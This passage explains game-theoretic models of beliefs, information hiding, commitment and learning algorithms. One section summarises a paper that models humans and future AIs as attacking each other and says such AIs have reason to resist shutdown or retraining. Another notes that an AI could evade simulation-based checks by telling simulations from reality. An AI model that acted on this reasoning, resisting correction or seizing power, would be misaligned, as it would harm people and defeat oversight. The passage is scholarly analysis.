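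A player who simulates the other learns the other's choice directly, so they need no conjecture about it in that round. But these equilibria still assume that the simulated player is right about how often the other simulates. If Bob underestimates how often Ann simulates, he will violate more often than the equilibrium predicts. Kovařík and colleagues also point out that the other side may supply false code or change it afterwards, and that the method fails if the AI can tell a simulation from the real situation.

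The value of simulating an opponent also depends on whether the simulator can foresee the result of the opponent's random choice. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies simulators who learn only the probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, a player gains nothing from learning that the opponent plays each option with probability 1/3, but a player who can foresee the opponent's next move can win every time.

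This weaker form of simulation no longer helps in the basic game of trust. In the paper's version, each side gains 20 from cooperation, and Alice loses 100 if the AI defects. Once she has paid for a simulation, she will trust any AI that cooperates at least five times in six, so the company has no reason to offer better odds. At those odds she only breaks even before counting the cost of the simulation, so she never simulates, and cooperation breaks down. Cooperation can recover if she can also trust the AI with only part of her money, because the company must then offer better odds to get the rest.

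### What dominance and maximin still offer

A strictly dominant strategy is the best response to every conjecture about what the other player will do, so a player who has one will choose well even with mistaken beliefs about the other player. Predicting that the other player will choose a dominant strategy requires correct beliefs about their payoffs and rationality, but not about what they expect.

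Prediction can undermine this argument. In the game of trust, defecting is never worse for the company than cooperating as long as Alice's decision doesn't depend on what its AI will do. Once she can simulate the AI, her decision does depend on it, and cooperating may be better for the company. A player can safely rely on dominance in the original table only if the other player can't predict that player's choice.

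Maximin has a similar limit. If Bob can foresee which card Ann will draw, her usual maximin strategy no longer guarantees −0.6. He violates exactly when she won't inspect, so she gets −1.8 on average. Always inspecting is then her safest strategy, and it guarantees −1. Maximin requires no belief about what Bob thinks, but Ann has to know her own payoffs, what Bob can do and what he can observe.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use dominance to predict conflict between humans and future AI systems that are about as capable as humans and have different goals. Under current law, a company may shut down or retrain such a system at will, so the system has reason to resist. Each side can either attack, by trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals.

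| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which attacking is the dominant strategy for both sides, so humans and AIs would both attack even if each were completely wrong about what the other believes. Attacking is also each side's maximin strategy.

The prediction does depend on the payoffs. Salib and Goldstein say that only the order of the payoffs matters, and they assume that a successful attack is worth more than peace. They acknowledge that the situation could instead be modeled as a stag hunt or a game of chicken. If attacking a peaceful opponent were worth 2,500 rather than 5,000, attacking would no longer be dominant and mutual peace would be a second equilibrium. Each side would then need to know what the other was going to do. The argument therefore holds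 even if a side is wrong about what the other is thinking, but it can fail if that side is wrong about what an attack would achieve.

Their proposed remedy is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue. Humans and AIs could then trade, and each exchange would be worth 3 to each side. One exchange is worth far less than the 5,000 from a successful attack, but 1,667 exchanges are worth more. If both sides trade for long enough, neither gains by attacking.

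However, this cooperative outcome requires the players to have far more accurate beliefs about each other than the prediction of conflict does. As Salib and Goldstein recognise, the new game is a stag hunt, in which mutual attack is still an equilibrium. Let V be the total value of peaceful trade to each side. If a side believes the other will cooperate with probability π, its expected payoff is πV from cooperating and 5000π + 1000(1 − π) from attacking, so it should cooperate only if π is at least 1000/(V − 4000).

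| Exchanges | Value of trade to each side | Confidence needed to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 4,000 | 12,000 | 12.5% |

When trade is worth only slightly more than an attack, slight doubt is enough to bring back the conflict. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade would be worth far more than that, and that cooperation would then also be the less risky equilibrium by Harsanyi and Selten's measure. With their numbers, cooperation is less risky once V exceeds 6,000. Even then, a side that followed maximin would attack, because attacking guarantees 1,000 and cooperating guarantees nothing.

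The model also works only if trade has no fixed end. It assumes that an attacker's total payoff is the same whenever the attack comes, so a side that attacks late loses what it has already earned. If it could keep those earnings, an attack would add 5,000 at any point, and cooperation would be worthwhile only if future trade were always worth at least that much. With earnings of 3 per exchange, the chance of trade ending after any given exchange could be at most 0.06 per cent.

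Salib and Goldstein say that coordination becomes harder if the two sides are unsure of each other's payoffs or doubt each other's rationality. They see law as part of the answer. Granting AIs rights early, while humans could still exploit them, would require a sacrifice, so it would be better evidence of humans' peaceful intentions than a promise. But humans would learn nothing from it about the AIs' goals or abilities. Salib and Goldstein partly address this by opposing comprehensive privacy rights for AIs, because such rights would make it harder for humans to judge how capable the systems are. Even good estimates of an AI's abilities, though, would not show how much it values trade or what it expects humans to do.

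## Repeated games in which one side is far better informed

In a repeated game, the worse-informed player can learn from what the other does. But a better-informed player who expects this can choose what to reveal, so the gap in information may never close. Even when the worse-informed player does learn, the other may keep an advantage.

### Hiding what one knows

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied this problem in the 1960s, in reports for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, describes one of their simplest examples. Chance picks one of two zero-sum games with equal probability, and Rowena and Colin play it for many rounds. Only Rowena knows which game it is. The table shows how much Colin pays her in each round.

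| | Game 1: left | Game 1: right | Game 2: left | Game 2: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After each round the players see each other's choices, but Colin doesn't find out what he has paid.

If they played only once, Rowena would choose top in game 1 and bottom in game 2. Colin would have to guess, so she would win 1/2 on average. If she played the same way in the repeated game, her first choice would reveal which game they were playing. Colin would then always choose right in game 1 and left in game 2, and she would win nothing after the first round.

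She does better if she ignores what she knows and tosses a coin between top and bottom in every round. Colin then learns nothing from her moves, and she wins 1/4 per round on average. In a game of n rounds, she can use her information in the last round, when revealing it no longer matters, which raises her average to 1/4 + 1/(4n). In a long game, her information adds almost nothing to her average.

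Sometimes it is best to reveal part of the information. In another of Renault's examples, each player knows the same as before, but Colin has three choices.

| | Game 1: left | Game 1: middle | Game 1: right | Game 2: left | Game 2: middle | Game 2: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| **Bottom** | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If Colin knows the game, he can hold Rowena to 0 by choosing middle in game 1 or left in game 2. If he learns nothing, he can hold her to 0 on average by choosing right. Rowena can do better by choosing a row at the start and playing it in every round, if she chooses top with probability 3/4 in game 1 and 1/4 in game 2. When Colin sees top, he gives game 1 a probability of 3/4. He then loses an average of 3 per round if he chooses left, and 1 if he chooses middle or right. The same reasoning applies when he sees bottom, so Rowena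 wins at least 1 per round on average.

Aumann and Maschler's theorem covers all such games. Let p be the probability of game 1, and let u(p) be the most Rowena can guarantee if she plays the same way in both games. In a long game, she can guarantee the value at p of u's concave envelope, the lowest concave function that is never below u. In the first example, u(p) = p(1 − p), which is already concave, so she should reveal nothing. In the second, u is 0 at 1/2 but 1 at both 1/4 and 3/4, and the envelope joins those two points with a straight line.

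Rowena can reach any point on such a line by revealing enough to move Colin's belief to one end or the other. She can't do better in the long run. If Colin knows her strategy, the average of his possible later beliefs equals his present belief, so that belief can't keep changing by large amounts forever. She must therefore eventually play almost the same way in both games, and from then on she can win little more than u at whatever belief he has reached.

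Colin may not know Rowena's strategy, but he can still hold her to 1/4 in the first example by keeping running averages of what she would have won if this were game 1 and what she would have won if it were game 2. If only the first average is above 1/4, he chooses right, and if only the second is, he chooses left. If both are above 1/4, he randomises, giving more weight to the column that stops the higher average from growing. A theorem David Blackwell published in 1956 implies that this method works in the long run. Tossing a coin each round would not be enough, because Rowena could then win an average of 1/2 per round in game 1 by always choosing top.

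These results concern average payoffs over a long game. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) extends the formula for the informed player's guaranteed payoff to other measures of long-run success.

*Using or Hiding Private Information?* (Jacquemet and Koessler, 2011) tested the theory in games of one to five rounds. In one game, the first example with payoffs ten times as large, revealing the information at once should earn an average of 1 over five rounds, while hiding it until the last round should earn 3. The informed subjects used their information very accurately when that was the best strategy, but they could not hide it completely when they should have. Even so, having information never lowered their average payoff, presumably because their opponents did not fully exploit what they revealed. The working paper reports that the value of information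 matched the theory in most cases. The published version is more cautious and emphasizes qualitative predictions, such as the decline in this value as the number of rounds grows.

### The commitment payoff

A player who knows how the other will respond can also profit by being predictable. The commitment payoff, or Stackelberg value, is the most a player can get by fixing a strategy, possibly a mixed one, when the other player best-responds to it. By convention, the other player breaks ties in the first player's favour.

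In the inspection game, if Ann commits to inspecting slightly more than a quarter of the time, Bob does better to comply. Her only loss then comes from inspecting and is about 0.25 per round, compared with 0.6 in equilibrium. If Bob commits to violating slightly less than a fifth of the time, Ann does better not to inspect, and he gets about 0.2 per round instead of the equilibrium payoff of 0.

Neither commitment makes the other player noticeably worse off than in equilibrium. Bob gets 0 when Ann commits, and Ann gets about −0.6 when Bob does. But the two commitments can't both succeed. If Ann inspects 26 per cent of the time and Bob violates 19 per cent of the time, each regardless of what the other does, she gets about −0.58 and he gets about −0.01.

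### Steering a learner

Ann can benefit from her commitment even if Bob doesn't know about it. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that a player can get arbitrarily close to the commitment payoff against any no-regret learner if none of the learner's strategies is weakly dominated.

The proof is simple in the inspection game. If Ann inspects with probability 0.26 in every round, each violation lowers Bob's payoff by 4 · 0.26 − 1 = 0.04 on average. If his expected regret after 100,000 rounds is 100, he has violated at most 100/0.04 = 2,500 times on average, and Ann's average payoff is at least about −0.30. As the game continues, Bob's regret per round shrinks towards zero and Ann's average payoff approaches −0.26.

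Ann doesn't need to know which no-regret rule Bob uses, but she needs to know his payoffs to work out that 26 per cent is enough. If she doesn't know them, she has to find the right mixture by experiment. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) shows that this is possible but may take exponentially many rounds. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) uses the term "Stackelberg regret" for the amount by which such a player falls short of the commitment payoff.

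Can Ann get even more than this? Deng and colleagues show that she can't if any of these conditions holds:

- the players' payoffs always add up to the same constant
- the learner's rule also makes swap regret per round shrink to zero
- the learner has only two strategies

The last condition holds for both players in the inspection game, so in the long run Ann can't average more than −0.25 against a no-regret Bob, and Bob can't average more than 0.2 against a no-regret Ann. With three strategies, a learner can lose much more. In an example adapted from Deng and colleagues, Rowena chooses the row and Colin is the learner.

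| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Rowena's commitment payoff is 0. She gains only when she plays bottom and Colin chooses right, but if she commits to playing bottom more than half the time, he prefers middle.

Suppose Colin always chooses whatever would have earned him the most so far, starting with left. Rowena plays top for 500 rounds and then bottom for 500. After the first half, left would have earned him 5, right 0 and middle −500. Once she switches, left loses its lead within a few rounds. Middle would now earn him 1 per round, but it takes the whole second half to make up its deficit. Colin therefore chooses right for almost all of the second half, and Rowena averages nearly 1 per round.

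Colin has almost no regret, because no single column would have earned him more than about 0 over the whole game. But he has a lot of swap regret, because he would have gained nearly 500 by playing middle whenever he played right. The same plan works against multiplicative weights and other common rules that favour the action with the best total so far.

These limits can weaken when the learner has private information or when there are other learners. In *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022), the learner has private information, and even a rule without swap regret may let the other player exceed the commitment payoff. The learner needs a stricter rule to prevent this. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which a player can't reach the commitment payoff when it is defined by the learners responding with a Nash equilibrium. The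 player can again guarantee the commitment payoff if it is defined using a correlated equilibrium instead.

### Reputation

Ann can also benefit from committing when the firms she faces reason correctly instead of following a fixed learning rule. Fudenberg and Levine proved this in 1989 for a patient player who meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and knows what happened before. If the opponents assign any positive probability to her being a type that always makes a particular choice, in every equilibrium she gets nearly as much as she would by committing to that choice, or more.

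Suppose each firm initially thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that Ann is the kind of inspector who always inspects. A firm violates only if it thinks the probability of an inspection is at most 1/4. If she then inspects, the probability that she always inspects rises at least fourfold, by Bayes' theorem. After three such inspections it is at least 64 per cent, which is above 1/4, so every later firm complies. If Ann inspects every time, therefore, at most three firms will violate.

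This reputation isn't worth having in the inspection game, because inspecting every firm gives Ann −1 per round. She would rather have a reputation for inspecting 26 per cent of firms. Fudenberg and Levine extended their result to mixed strategies in 1992, so Ann can secure nearly −0.25 per round if firms think she might be that type.

The argument depends on opponents who care only about the present round. A firm that will face Ann for years may accept a loss now to influence what she does later. *Bayesian repeated games and reputation* (2015) considers two long-lived players who each know only their own payoffs. If neither discounts the future and each can punish the other effectively without knowing the other's payoffs, every equilibrium gives the same payoffs as one in which both players fully reveal their own. This result does not extend to players who discount the future slightly.

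### Mistaken beliefs that pay

Ann may also keep to a commitment because she is wrong about Bob. In Heller and Winter's *Biased-Belief Equilibrium* (2019), each player has a rule that turns the opponent's real strategy into a perceived one, and best-responds to the perceived strategy. The rules are in equilibrium if neither player could raise their real payoff with a different rule, given how play would then change.

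Suppose Ann is convinced that Bob violates a fifth of the time, and nothing he does can change her mind. She is then indifferent between inspecting and not, so she is willing to inspect a quarter of the time. Bob has accurate beliefs and complies, which is a best response. Ann is wrong about him, since he never violates, but she gets −0.25. If she corrected her mistake, she would stop inspecting, and he would start violating.

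Heller and Winter prove that every game has an equilibrium in which one player has a fixed belief and gets the commitment payoff (excluding commitment to dominated strategies), while the other has accurate beliefs. They therefore reject the usual assumption that experience corrects mistakes, and think it may even reinforce a mistaken belief that improves the holder's results.

Ann's mistake is pessimistic, but Heller and Winter find that wishful thinking is stable in many common games. In games like the stag hunt, where each player wants to contribute more if the other does, players may stay optimistic about each other because their optimism makes both contribute more.

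A false belief benefits its holder only if the holder cannot easily abandon it and the opponent can recognise it. Heller and Winter suggest that ideology, personality or a choice of biased news sources could produce such beliefs. It is hard to see how an inspector could keep expecting violations after years of finding none, although a law fixing the inspection rate would have the same effect on Bob. The theory also needs restrictions on which biases are possible and how opponents react to them. Without these restrictions, it allows almost any outcome in many games, provided each player gets more than the other could hold them to.

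### When both players choose how to learn

The results on steering take the learner's rule as given, but a rational Bob would choose his rule with Ann's in mind. *Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) therefore studies a larger game in which each player's strategy is a learning algorithm. The game to be repeated is drawn at random from a known distribution, and each player receives a signal about which game it is. The players then choose their algorithms, and a pair of algorithms is in equilibrium if neither player can gain in the long run by switching to another algorithm.

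A player who knows the game for certain can always get the commitment payoff in some equilibrium. She plays her commitment strategy in every round, and the other player uses a no-swap-regret algorithm. Neither can gain by switching, because the algorithm learns to best-respond to her fixed strategy, and no other strategy would earn her more than the commitment payoff against the algorithm.

The less-informed player has no such assurance. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove this with two equally likely games. In the version below, Rowena knows which game they are playing and Colin receives no useful signal.

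| | Game 1: left | Game 1: right | Game 2: left | Game 2: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 16, 1 | 16, −32 | 1, 1 | 0, −32 |
| **Bottom** | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0.9, 0 | 0.1, 2 |

Colin's own payoffs are the same in both games, so they don't help him tell the games apart. In game 1 Rowena always prefers top, so Colin's best commitment is left, which gets him 1. In game 2, if he commits to right, Rowena will respond with bottom and he will get 2. His average commitment payoff is 1.5.

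To average 1.5, Colin would have to choose right only in game 2. But Rowena gets just 0.1 when he does so, and she could get 1 by behaving as if they were playing game 1. He can't choose right in both games either, because he would lose 32 per round in game 1. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that no equilibrium between algorithms gives him that average. With suitably adjusted payoffs, the same holds even if he has a signal that is almost always correct.

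In a variant of this example, Colin does learn which game he is playing but still can't get his commitment payoff. If he used his knowledge to demand more, Rowena would switch to an algorithm that kept him from learning. He could get his commitment payoff if he learned which game he was playing from a source that didn't depend on her behaviour.

If neither player is certain at the start which game they are playing, the one with the better signal no longer has a guaranteed advantage. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give an example in which one player's payoffs reveal the game after a single round, while the other's are the same in both possible games. The player with the worse signal can then become fully informed first.

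Even when both players know the game, they may not both want to use a learning algorithm. According to Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* shows that two no-swap-regret algorithms can be in equilibrium only if the repeated game has an equilibrium in pure strategies. The inspection game has none. If Ann and Bob both used such algorithms, Ann would average −0.6 and Bob 0, and Ann could gain by switching to a fixed inspection rate of 26 per cent. Bob could also gain by committing to a fixed strategy, so knowing the payoffs doesn't determine who commits and who learns.

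### People against learning algorithms

Players can also differ in how well they learn, even if both know the payoffs. In *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi had 76 people play a game with two strategies per player whose only equilibrium is mixed. Each person played 100 rounds against fictitious play and 100 against an algorithm that also considers how its own past choices affect the opponent.

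In equilibrium, both players earn the same, and each uses one action a third of the time and the other two-thirds. The action that can earn the highest payoff, 100 points, is the one Player 1 should use two-thirds of the time but Player 2 only a third of the time, so Player 2 has to resist an attractive option.

People playing as Player 1 earned more and played closer to equilibrium than those playing as Player 2. They also earned more against fictitious play than against the more sophisticated algorithm, but the choice of algorithm made no significant difference for Player 2. In a separate experiment, 64 people played each other, and only 15 per cent of those playing as Player 2 outscored their opponent. People in that role chose the tempting action 48 per cent of the time in the first 100 rounds and 45 per cent in the second 100, instead of a third of the time.

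A hundred rounds with full feedback were therefore not enough to remove the disadvantage. But the experiment provides little evidence about far more capable opponents, because Griessinger and colleagues gave the algorithms the settings that best described human players. The role a person played mattered more than which algorithm they faced.

### Equilibrium in a larger game

When Ann inspects 26 per cent of the time and Bob complies, their strategies are not an equilibrium of the inspection game, because Ann would gain today by not inspecting. The same strategies can still be part of an equilibrium of a larger game.

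| Stable play | Larger game | What has to be accurate |
|---|---|---|
| **Rowena hides which game it is** | The repeated game, with a common prior over the two games | The probability of each game |
| **Ann commits and Bob learns** | A choice of learning algorithms | Ann's knowledge of Bob's payoffs and kind of algorithm |
| **Ann keeps a reputation** | The repeated game, with several possible types of Ann | The firms' beliefs about how common each type is and how it behaves |
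| **Ann keeps a false belief** | A game in which biases are also strategies | Bob's view of what Ann will do |

In the second case, Bob needs very little knowledge and no beliefs about Ann. His algorithm does nearly as well against her fixed strategy as if he had known it from the start.

Equilibria also exist when the players' interests partly agree. Robert Simon, Stanisław Spież and Henryk Toruńczyk proved in 1995 that a repeated game in which one side is fully informed always has an equilibrium if the players care about their long-run average payoffs. As Renault explains, the informed player uses the first few moves as a code to reveal some of what they know. Both players then follow an agreed pattern of choices, and each punishes the other for departing from it.

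But some lasting patterns are not equilibria even of a larger game. In the example where Rowena played top for 500 rounds and then bottom, Colin could have gained almost 500 by using a rule that responded to the change. He kept losing because he never compared his rule with another. If he switched to a no-swap-regret algorithm, Rowena could no longer average more than her commitment payoff of 0 in the long run.
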